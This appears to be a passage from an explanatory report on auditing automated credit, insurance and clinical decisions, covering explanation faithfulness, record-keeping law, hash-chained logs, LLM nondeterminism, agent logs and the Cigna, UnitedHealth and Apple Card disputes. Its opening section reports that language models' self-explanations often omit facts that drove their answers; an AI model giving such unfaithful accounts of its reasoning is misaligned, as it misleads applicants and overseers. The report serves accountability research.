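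The lender can test the stated reasons by changing the file and running the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used this kind of check and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the facts that most affect a model's answer with the facts its explanation mentions.

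For Marta, the results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As received | 18 |
| Without the missed payment | 4 |
| With steady employment | 17 |

The notice should list the missed payment but not employment. Running each version only once could easily have given the wrong impression. The lender should also test facts the model didn't mention, such as her address, because the experiments above suggest that omissions are common. The lender can run these tests only if it still has access to the version of the model that assessed her, which is harder to ensure with language models than with scorecards.

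A loan officer can also make the decision independently under the lender's written criteria and give their own reasons for it. Those reasons are truthful only if the officer applied the criteria. If the officer just approves the model's recommendation and copies its text, the notice still gives untested reasons. It is safer to use the language model only to fill in a scorecard's inputs, which an employee can check.

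An EU applicant who is entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to her data should likewise get more than the model's rationale. The lender can tell her which data and instructions the model received, and how the recommendation changed when the lender altered her data.

Hospital notes should keep the model's text separate from the doctor's reasons. "The system suggested sepsis and listed a rising heart rate. I examined the patient, found him confused and short of breath, and started antibiotics" is accurate if the doctor did those things. "The system detected sepsis because of the rising heart rate" gives a cause for the model's output that nobody on the ward knows to be true.

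## What must an audit trail record, and what makes it trustworthy?

To retest the reasons for a loan refusal after two years, a lender needs the applicant's file, the model and the cut-off as they were on the day of the refusal. Existing laws only partly require lenders to keep these. A lender that does keep them may still be unable to show that nobody has changed them since.

### What firms have to keep, and for how long

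Lawmakers wrote only the first four of these rules with AI in mind:

| Rule | Who | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Makers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Makers | Technical and quality-management documents, assessors' decisions | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
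| AI Act, Article 19 | Makers | Logs under their control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations using the system | Logs under their control | At least six months |
| Regulation B, § 1002.12(b) | US lenders | Applications, information used to evaluate them, notices | 25 months after the notice (generally 12 for business credit) |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Trading and customer records, business messages | Mostly three or six years |
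| MiFID II, Article 17(2), and Delegated Regulation 2017/589, Article 28 | High-frequency trading firms in the EU | Every order in time sequence, including cancelled ones | Five years |
| HIPAA security rule, 45 CFR § 164.312(b) | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Mechanisms that record activity in systems holding electronic health data | No set period for logs |
| 21 CFR Part 11, § 11.10(e) | Companies keeping electronic records under FDA rules, e.g. for drug trials | Time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted a record | As long as the record itself |

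The AI Act doesn't list what a credit-scoring log must contain. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, logs must record events that help people spot risks and major changes, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. These purposes don't include reconstructing one person's case. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A maker of scoring software could argue that times, scores and error messages are enough, but a supervisor might reply that nobody can trace a score without its inputs.

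Six months is also short, given that CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract lasted more than five years. However, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a period that suits the system's purpose, and banks must keep the logs with the documents they already keep under financial law. A bank that deleted its loan logs after six months would be taking a risk. The maker's technical documents are kept much longer, so an authority could still read how a model worked years after all records of applicants' scores had been deleted. None of these duties applies to credit scoring before December 2027.

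In the US, Regulation B covers more of a case like Marta's. The CFPB requires a lender to keep the application and any other recorded information used to evaluate it. That seems to include the credit-bureau file and, less clearly, the model version. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender that decides by computer can keep just the items it entered into the system, and it needn't store a copy of each notice if it can regenerate one. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, but a lender may lawfully delete the evidence almost three years before that deadline unless it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit.

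The two health rules mainly cover who used or changed a record. A log that meets the HIPAA standard could show that a nurse opened the surgical patient's chart at 3:12 a.m., but not which readings had raised his sepsis score.

### Reconstructing Marta's refusal

Suppose Marta complains two years after the refusal. By then, the bureau has corrected her file and the lender has replaced its scorecard. To reconstruct the decision, the lender needs all of the following:

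| What the lender should have stored | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | With the corrected file, the old scorecard gives Marta up to 140 points, so the refusal makes no sense |
| Where each input came from, and when | Nobody can tell whether the bureau or the lender mixed up the two people |
| The code that turned raw data into inputs | Marta has a second card with the same limit that she never uses. Her card use is 88% if the code ignores that card and 44% if it counts it |
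| Model version | The lender explains a calculation that it didn't use |
| Cut-off | A score of 95 doesn't show whether she passed |
| Output | The lender can rerun the model but has no result to compare |
| Explanation, with its method and baseline | Nobody can check whether card use or payment history belonged first |
| What the reviewer saw and did | A refusal by software alone looks the same as one that an employee considered |
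| The notice | The lender can't show which reasons Marta received |

The lender has to store copies of its inputs, because a link to Marta's bureau file would now lead to the corrected version. It also has to record both the date each fact refers to and the date it received that fact. If the bureau corrects a March entry in June, a database that keeps only the date the fact refers to will make it look as if the lender had the correct information in March and ignored it.

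Records of the human reviewer are often the weakest part of an audit trail. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on the system's inputs, outputs, versions and errors, and miss failures in how people delegate work or oversee it. The privacy association IAPP suggests that evidence of oversight include items such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and where a difficult case goes next.

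Even these details don't show that the reviewer thought about the case, but the order of events can provide some evidence. If a loan officer saved an assessment of Marta before the screen displayed her 95 points, the officer can't have copied it from the model. An assessment saved four seconds after the score appeared is much weaker evidence of independent judgement.

### How a hash chain reveals edits

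*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, states that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence." The usual remedy relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code for the functions in common use, such as SHA-256.

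In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here is a chain for Marta's refusal, with invented four-character codes (SHA-256 codes have 64 characters):

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:02:11, credit file received, one missed payment | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2. 10:02:12, score 95, refused, no employee review | 7c0e | e95b |
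| 3. 10:02:40, notice sent | 19d8 | 4b27 |

After Marta complains, an employee changes entry 2 to "refused after employee review". Anyone who recalculates the entry's hash now gets e95b instead of the stored 7c0e. If the employee replaces the stored hash as well, entry 3's hash, 19d8, no longer matches, because it was calculated using 7c0e. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash.

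Someone who controls the whole log can do that in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. The lender therefore has to lodge a hash with an outsider, such as a timestamping service. If it lodged 19d8 on the evening of the refusal, a chain that now ends in 4b27 shows that the log was edited. This protects only what was in the log by that evening. An employee who changed entry 2 and recomputed the chain that afternoon, before the hash was lodged, would not be detected.

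The SEC used to require US brokers to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, brokers can instead use a system that allows changes, if the system keeps a full audit trail and can recreate the original record.

Hashing a log doesn't make its entries accurate. If the bureau sends the wrong person's missed payment, the chain preserves that mistake. Software can also introduce false entries. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of AI systems on invented financial tasks. The logs for Anthropic's models listed a temperature of zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, but the software hadn't sent any temperature. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from real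 decisions.

A chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. In a later study, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) took the logs of 48 runs in which AI agents had used software tools and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. The damaged logs still agreed perfectly across repeated runs and passed a format check. Checking for tools the task required caught only half of the damaged logs, while comparing them with a separate record, which the software made as each tool finished, caught all of them.

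Both records came from the same program, though, so an event missing from both would have gone unnoticed. Marta's lender could check its log for missing credit requests by comparing it with the credit bureau's own list of requests received.

### Running the old case again

Replay is easy for a scorecard. The sum 40 + 35 + 5 + 15 is 95 on any computer, so a different result means the lender has the wrong data or version. The 800-tree model is nearly as easy to replay if the lender has kept the trees and the software that ran them.

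A language model that the lender rents over the internet is much harder to document in an audit trail, partly because the provider can change it without notice. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged calls to several commercial models on 1 September 2026. One call requested "mistral-large-latest" and got the same label back, which doesn't show which version answered. The providers didn't disclose their default settings, so the study had to log them as unknown.

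Models can also become unavailable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, compared eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Nobody can now repeat the study as designed. These were open models, so a lender that had downloaded its own copies could have kept running them.

The text that reaches the model can change too. Many systems search for documents before answering. If the lender revises its income policy in May, a June replay of a March refusal may use the new policy. The lender should store the passages the search returned, in the order the model received them.

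A lender has to store the complete text that the model received, including anything the lender's software added, because even a different date can change the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for one Llama model inserts a date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts.

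### Why identical requests give different answers

Identical requests to a language model often produce different answers, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers at each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

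Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that servers process several customers' requests together, and that the number of requests affects the order in which numbers are added. Other customers' traffic can therefore alter the numbers calculated for Marta's file. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

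The lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a loan recommendation, the two almost equally likely words might be "refuse" and "approve", so borderline applicants are the most likely to get a different result when the model is rerun.

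When the lab fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the order also slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models.

Different chips can still give different results. Cooper and colleagues got the largest part of the calculation to match exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their method doesn't cover the rest. A lender that runs a model on its own servers can apply such fixes itself, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to apply them.

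Models differ widely in how consistently they repeat their outputs on financial tasks. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports, with 16 runs per condition. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, had a consistency of only 12.5%.

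Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work, but their conclusion may be too general. Sarkar also found GPT-OSS-120B much less consistent than GPT-OSS-20B, yet Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model was about as consistent as its 8-billion-parameter one. A lender should test the model it plans to use rather than judge by size.

### What a replay can establish

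A lender can replay a decision without calling the model again if it has stored the model's response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which software files each response under a hash of the complete request and uses the stored copy in a replay. This lets the lender check what its own software did with the recommendation, but not whether the model would make the same recommendation again. Asking the model to explain its old decision doesn't show that either, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that doing so isn't a replay.

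A lender that still has the model version it used can run Marta's file many times. If 18 of 20 runs end in a refusal, the recorded refusal is unsurprising. If only two do, the record may still be accurate, but Marta was mostly unlucky. She then has a good argument for a new decision, which she couldn't have learned from any list of reasons.

Two or three runs aren't enough to show that a system answers consistently. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, and eight runs will all agree in about 43%.

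A system can also be consistently wrong. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had two AI checkers decide whether a banking assistant could go ahead with an action, in 108 invented situations with explicit rules:

| Checker | Average agreement between its own repeated verdicts | Verdicts that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 93.1% | 82.6% |
| Classifier with fixed categories | 98.7% | 54.5% |

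An auditor who tested only whether verdicts repeated would have preferred the classifier.

### When an agent takes the steps

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with an AI agent, a language model that can use other software. The agent fetches Marta's credit file, calls a second agent to check her income and proposes a decision. The audit trail has to record these steps, because the agent can reach the same decision through different steps.

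The 2,957 runs that Khatchadourian analysed included three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 at each of 50 invented data problems. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

*DFAH-Bench* repeated this kind of test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, again with three runs per case. On average, 94–95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% took the most common path, which includes the tools' inputs and results. With three runs, that share would be 33% if every run took a different path, so 45% is close to complete disagreement.

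In one case, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem to a human. But one run searched for past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. A log of only the tool names would have made the three runs look identical.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for controlling agents, proposes a permission entry for every attempted tool call, plus a start and an end entry for every call that goes ahead. For Marta, a shortened log might look like this:

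| Time | Who acted | Action | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Loan agent, run 381 | Requested her credit file | Allowed under lending policy |
| 10:02:15 | Loan agent, run 381 | Sent her bank statements to the income agent, run 382 | Allowed, read-only |
| 10:02:21 | Income agent, run 382 | Tried to email her employer | Denied, no consent from Marta |
| 10:02:30 | Income agent, run 382 | Returned "income not confirmed" | Allowed |
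| 10:02:34 | Loan agent, run 381 | Proposed a refusal | Needs an employee's approval |
| 10:09:02 | L. Novak, loan officer | Approved the refusal | May decide loans up to €20,000 |
| 10:09:03 | Loan agent, run 381 | Sent the notice | Novak's approval |

The log must include the denied email. Without it, "income not confirmed" looks like a finding about Marta, when the lender's own software had blocked the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping observations, such as a tool's response, separate from a model's interpretation of them. Here the bank statements are the observation, and the log should point to a stored copy of them.

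Each run needs its own number because the "income agent" may use a different model version or have different permissions on different days. The number should link to the exact configuration, the agent's permissions and the earlier run that started this one. An investigator can then trace any action back to the employee or policy that allowed it, and check that the loan agent didn't give the income agent permissions that the loan agent itself lacked.

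A log entry that an action was permitted doesn't show that the permission was justified. In another *DFAH-Bench* test, a banking assistant tried to approve a referral offer that had an expiry date. The classifier allowed the approval in all 40 requests that didn't contain the current date, although the rules called for a review when such information was missing. The log should therefore include the information on which each permission was based.

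Those checks covered only actions that changed something, so the assistant could read data without them. A hospital's audit trail would also need to record reads, because an agent can breach a patient's privacy just by opening the wrong chart.

### Standards and access to vendors' records

As of October 2026, no published European standard for the AI Act specified what a high-risk system must log. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. In the meantime, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* matches the purposes in Article 12 to tools engineers already use, such as logs of each output and unique identifiers for datasets.

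OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the details of model and tool calls, which makes logs from different products easier to combine. Developers use it mainly to find faults. It has advised leaving out prompts and answers by default, since they may contain sensitive data. A lender that relied on that default would not record the text it needs for a replay.

An audit trail can also have gaps when a lender rents its scoring system from a vendor. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs "under their control", and the lender may control little more than the scores. The vendor must keep its own logs, but perhaps only for six months. The contract should give the lender copies of the logs, notice of every model change, and access to old versions of the model for as long as applicants can dispute a decision.

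Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of inspection and audit. These rights give banks some leverage over their vendors, but they don't oblige a vendor to keep an old model running.

### Privacy and storage costs

If someone steals a complete record of Marta's application, they get all of its details. The GDPR also forbids firms to keep personal data longer than they need it, so the lender will eventually have to delete hers. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

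One solution is to put only a hash of her data in the chain and store the data elsewhere, so that the lender can delete them without affecting the chain. The lender should add a long random number to the data before hashing them, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise someone could calculate the hash of every possible score and see which one matches. The log should also record when the lender has deleted or withheld data, so that a reviewer doesn't assume the system never captured them.

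Storage is cheap for most lending. If a lender gets 10,000 applications a day and keeps 50 kilobytes for each, it will hold about 380 gigabytes after 25 months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, that costs less than €10 a month. An agent's records, if they include every document and tool response, might be a hundred times larger and would still cost less than €1,000 a month.

Keeping an old model usable is more expensive than storing its inputs and outputs. A large language model needs costly chips and compatible software, which the lender would have to maintain or rebuild to investigate an occasional complaint. The lender may reasonably decide to keep the complete inputs and outputs but not the ability to rerun the model. In that case, it should run borderline applications several times before deciding, because it won't be able to check later whether a refusal was due to random variation.

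## What have records shown when decisions were disputed?

Patients and borrowers have challenged automated recommendations in court and before regulators. In these disputes, logs and letters have been good evidence of what happened and when, but much weaker evidence of whether a reviewer paid attention, why a company acted as it did, or whether a decision was right.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

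In March 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna denies some claims for tests patients have already had. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor signs a denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

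At that pace, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna replied that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the program automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the rest. It also said that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. In its answer to the patients' complaint (2025), Cigna likewise denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is about as interpretable as a system can be, since "we don't cover this test for this diagnosis" fully explains any mismatch, but the dispute is over whether a human judged the case.

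Both sides' figures could be right. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about five million and paid 4.7 million. But the share it paid doesn't show how the doctors handled the denied claims.

Timing can show that a review was cursory, because some tasks take a minimum amount of time. Nobody can open a patient's file, find out why a doctor ordered a test and compare that with a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. If the average is 1.2 seconds, there can be few exceptions, since at most one claim in 50 can have taken a full minute. ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time, though. A log of when each file was open and when the doctor signed could identify the exceptions, which an average can't do.

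Logs can't show what a doctor was thinking. A doctor who signed a decision in one second may have known the policy by heart and thought a mismatch was sufficient reason for it, or may not have looked at the screen. A long review time isn't good evidence of thought either, since a file can stay open for four minutes while the reviewer answers email. Timing data can therefore rule out a careful review but can't prove that one took place.

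A company and its staff can disagree about what a recorded time means. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined spreadsheets that Cigna used to track its medical directors, which listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request to approve care in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while Debby Day, a former medical director, said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. The reporters multiplied each doctor's number of cases by the handle times and divided by hours worked, which reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. Cigna said the reporters' copy was inaccurate but did not say how.

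Day was slower than most of her colleagues because, she said, she checked the nurses' work. She said she once found a recommendation to refuse a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip. The time she spent on these checks would have counted against her in the spreadsheet. She also asked how often medical directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, but said nobody would tell her.

Other documents are better evidence of motive. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated in a company presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The company says that such savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that it doesn't profit from denials. The presentation shows that Cigna weighed the savings, but it doesn't show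 whether patients needed the tests.

One patient's case shows that a slower review can also go wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an independent review, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

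### What Cigna's letters proved in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) relied heavily on Cigna's own records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx hadn't handled their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on it.

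Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he only learned what Cigna was doing from the 2023 article. Because of the letter, the court wouldn't excuse his delay and dismissed two of his claims as too late. It kept a third because the timeliness of that claim depended on when he had "actual knowledge" of the practice, and receiving the letter didn't prove that he understood it.

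The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx. The court rejected this reading of the plans because it thought a medical director who just "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision hasn't made that decision. But at that stage the court had to assume the patients' account was true, so it didn't decide whether Cigna's doctors had actually done this.

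By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna's witnesses are testifying once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

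### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the families of members who had died sued the company over nH Predict, a tool that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care.

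UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth, mostly nurses and therapists, use nH Predict to plan patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether they still need care. Coordinators can approve more days, but only naviHealth's roughly 122 medical directors can refuse them. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

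The same log could fit both UnitedHealth's account and the patients'. Suppose nH Predict estimates that Harold will need 16 days. A coordinator schedules a review for day 15, a doctor signs a denial that afternoon, and coverage ends on day 17. In UnitedHealth's account, the prediction determined when the doctor reviewed Harold's case, while in the patients' account it determined the result. Many denials around the predicted date wouldn't show which account is right, because that is when the reviews take place.

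A better test would compare similar patients, some of whom doctors reviewed on the predicted date and others on different dates. If the doctors refused coverage for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, the prediction probably influenced them. It would also help to know whether the doctors had opened the nH Predict report and whether managers judged staff by how closely patients' stays matched the predictions.

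### The claims and documents the court allowed

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether it kept that promise, but won't decide whether a patient such as Harold needed a 17th day.

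UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, partly because splitting the process would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled what the company had to hand over:

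| UnitedHealth must provide | It may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
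| Documents on the savings it expected on this care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Records of its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |
| Names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | Names of the thousands involved across the whole class |

Refusing access to the source code makes sense for a claim about who made the decisions. Even a perfect explanation of how nH Predict arrived at 16 days wouldn't show whether a doctor treated that number as binding, but a manager's email might. Without the code and data, however, the patients can't rerun the tool to test its predictions.

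UnitedHealth must also produce documents from as early as January 2017, although it says it only began using nH Predict in July 2019. This lets the patients compare its practices before and after. The court cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The increase suggests that the tool may have led to more denials, but naviHealth started managing the care at the same time, so its new staff and policies could explain some or all of it.

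### Why overturned appeals don't give an error rate

According to the law firm AGG, the patients allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That rate refers to the share of appealed denials that were later reversed.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and 180 of the appeals succeed. That is a 90% success rate, but nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked ones were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

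The 200 aren't a random sample, either. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a relative with time to collect the paperwork. An appeal can also succeed because the nursing home sent in a missing document, in which case the denial may have been reasonable at the time. Even a reliable error rate for denials wouldn't apply to nH Predict unless the tool had caused those denials.

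A 90% success rate on appeal is a good reason to demand that independent doctors review a random sample of denials. Reviewing about 400 would give an error rate accurate to within roughly five percentage points. The insurer has the files and could arrange this at any time.

The patients may not need an error rate to win. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had been promised. On this theory, even members whose denials were medically right paid too much. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late.

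Under Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card offered him far more credit than his wife. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak made a similar complaint. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

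Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed data on about 400,000 New York applicants, according to the regulator's announcement, which MacDailyNews (2021) reprinted. *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* explains that they looked for disparate treatment, meaning that the bank had deliberately judged applicants by sex, and for disparate impact, which they tested by checking whether the bank's decisions had led to unequal outcomes. They found no violation of fair-lending law. Women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes.

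The result of such a comparison depends on which characteristics the analyst holds equal. Here is an invented example:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Short credit history | 200 of 400 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| All applicants | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

The lender treats men and women with equally long credit histories identically but approves fewer women overall, perhaps because many women had used accounts in their husbands' names and so had shorter histories of their own. Such a gap could be unlawful under the effects test. The regulator's superintendent called the inquiry "a reminder of disparities in access to credit".

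The couples who complained had much less information. According to the regulator's announcement in Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate...*, many thought they should get the same offer as their spouse because they shared bank accounts or credit cards, even if one of them was only an authorised user of the other's card. But a lender can treat an authorised user differently from the person who has to pay the bill. If the bank had briefly explained this when it set the limits, it might have prevented some of the complaints. US law doesn't always require such an explanation, since a customer who accepts a card with a low limit may not be entitled to an adverse action notice.

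The regulator concluded that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had damaged people's trust in the decisions, according to Banking Dive. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing their credit terms. Apple and Goldman Sachs dropped this rule during the investigation and tried to explain decisions better.

The discrimination inquiry ended with the 2021 report. A regulator repeating the disparate-impact test today would probably have to rely on state law, because the CFPB has since removed the effects test from Regulation B.

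### Hospital logs in malpractice cases

Electronic health record systems log who opened, added to or changed a patient's chart, and when. The copy of the chart given to a family usually leaves out this log, so lawyers have to ask for it separately. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to produce one because it could show how involved an attending doctor had been in a patient's emergency care. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered the release of a log covering a patient's care after surgery. Neither ruling decided whether anyone had been negligent.

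Suppose the man with the sepsis alert collapses at 5:50 a.m. and later dies. His family's lawyer might get a log like this:

| Log entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10, alert sent to the ward's screen | The system raised the alarm well before he collapsed | Whether anyone was near the screen |
| 3:12, chart open for nine seconds under the nurse's login | Someone saw the chart, or could have | Whether it was the nurse, and whether she read the alert |
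| No antibiotics ordered before 5:50 | Nobody entered an order | Whether the nurse phoned a doctor, who told her to wait |
| 9:15, note added for 3:15: "patient comfortable" | She wrote the note six hours later, after the collapse | Whether she remembered it correctly or was covering up a mistake |

The last entry would probably get the most attention in court. A chart that displays only "3:15" makes the note look as if it was written then, while the log shows it was written later. But nurses often write notes late because they were busy with patients. To find out whether this note is honest, the lawyer would need other evidence, such as phone records, monitor readings and testimony from whoever was in the room.

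No published malpractice ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on whether a doctor or nurse followed or ignored an AI alert. Such alerts may still have played a part in malpractice claims, since many claims settle without a ruling and a case about an alert from 2024 could easily take until 2028.

When such a case does reach a court, the lawyers will need evidence beyond the hospital's own log, including the system's track record on that ward. If four in five alerts were false, dismissing one wasn't necessarily careless, although failing to check on the patient might have been. A doctor who followed an alert didn't necessarily act reasonably either.

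### The accused party usually holds the records

Cigna, UnitedHealth, Goldman Sachs and the hospitals each held most of the records that could have shown whether they were at fault. Outsiders got access in different ways, which affected what they could prove.

ProPublica took its figures from internal documents. Cigna could call some of these inaccurate without providing a correct version, and readers could not check. The patients suing UnitedHealth waited 28 months after their first complaint for the order requiring the company to hand over many of the documents on nH Predict. New York's regulator could examine the data of 400,000 applicants because it supervises the bank, but no applicant could have done so.

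A party that holds all the records can also benefit from a gap in them. Three of Cigna's patients lost part of their case because the company had no PxDx letters for them. Cigna's records may well be correct, but the patients had no independent list of PxDx denials to check them against. Storing hashes of the records with an outsider wouldn't have helped, because hashes can't reveal a letter that Cigna never recorded.

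The records that people receive can partly make up for this. CK could challenge Dun & Bradstreet's explanation because it contradicted the refusal she had received. Rentsch's 2016 letter is evidence that PxDx handled his insurance claim, whatever Cigna's files contain, but he also lost two of his legal claims because of it.
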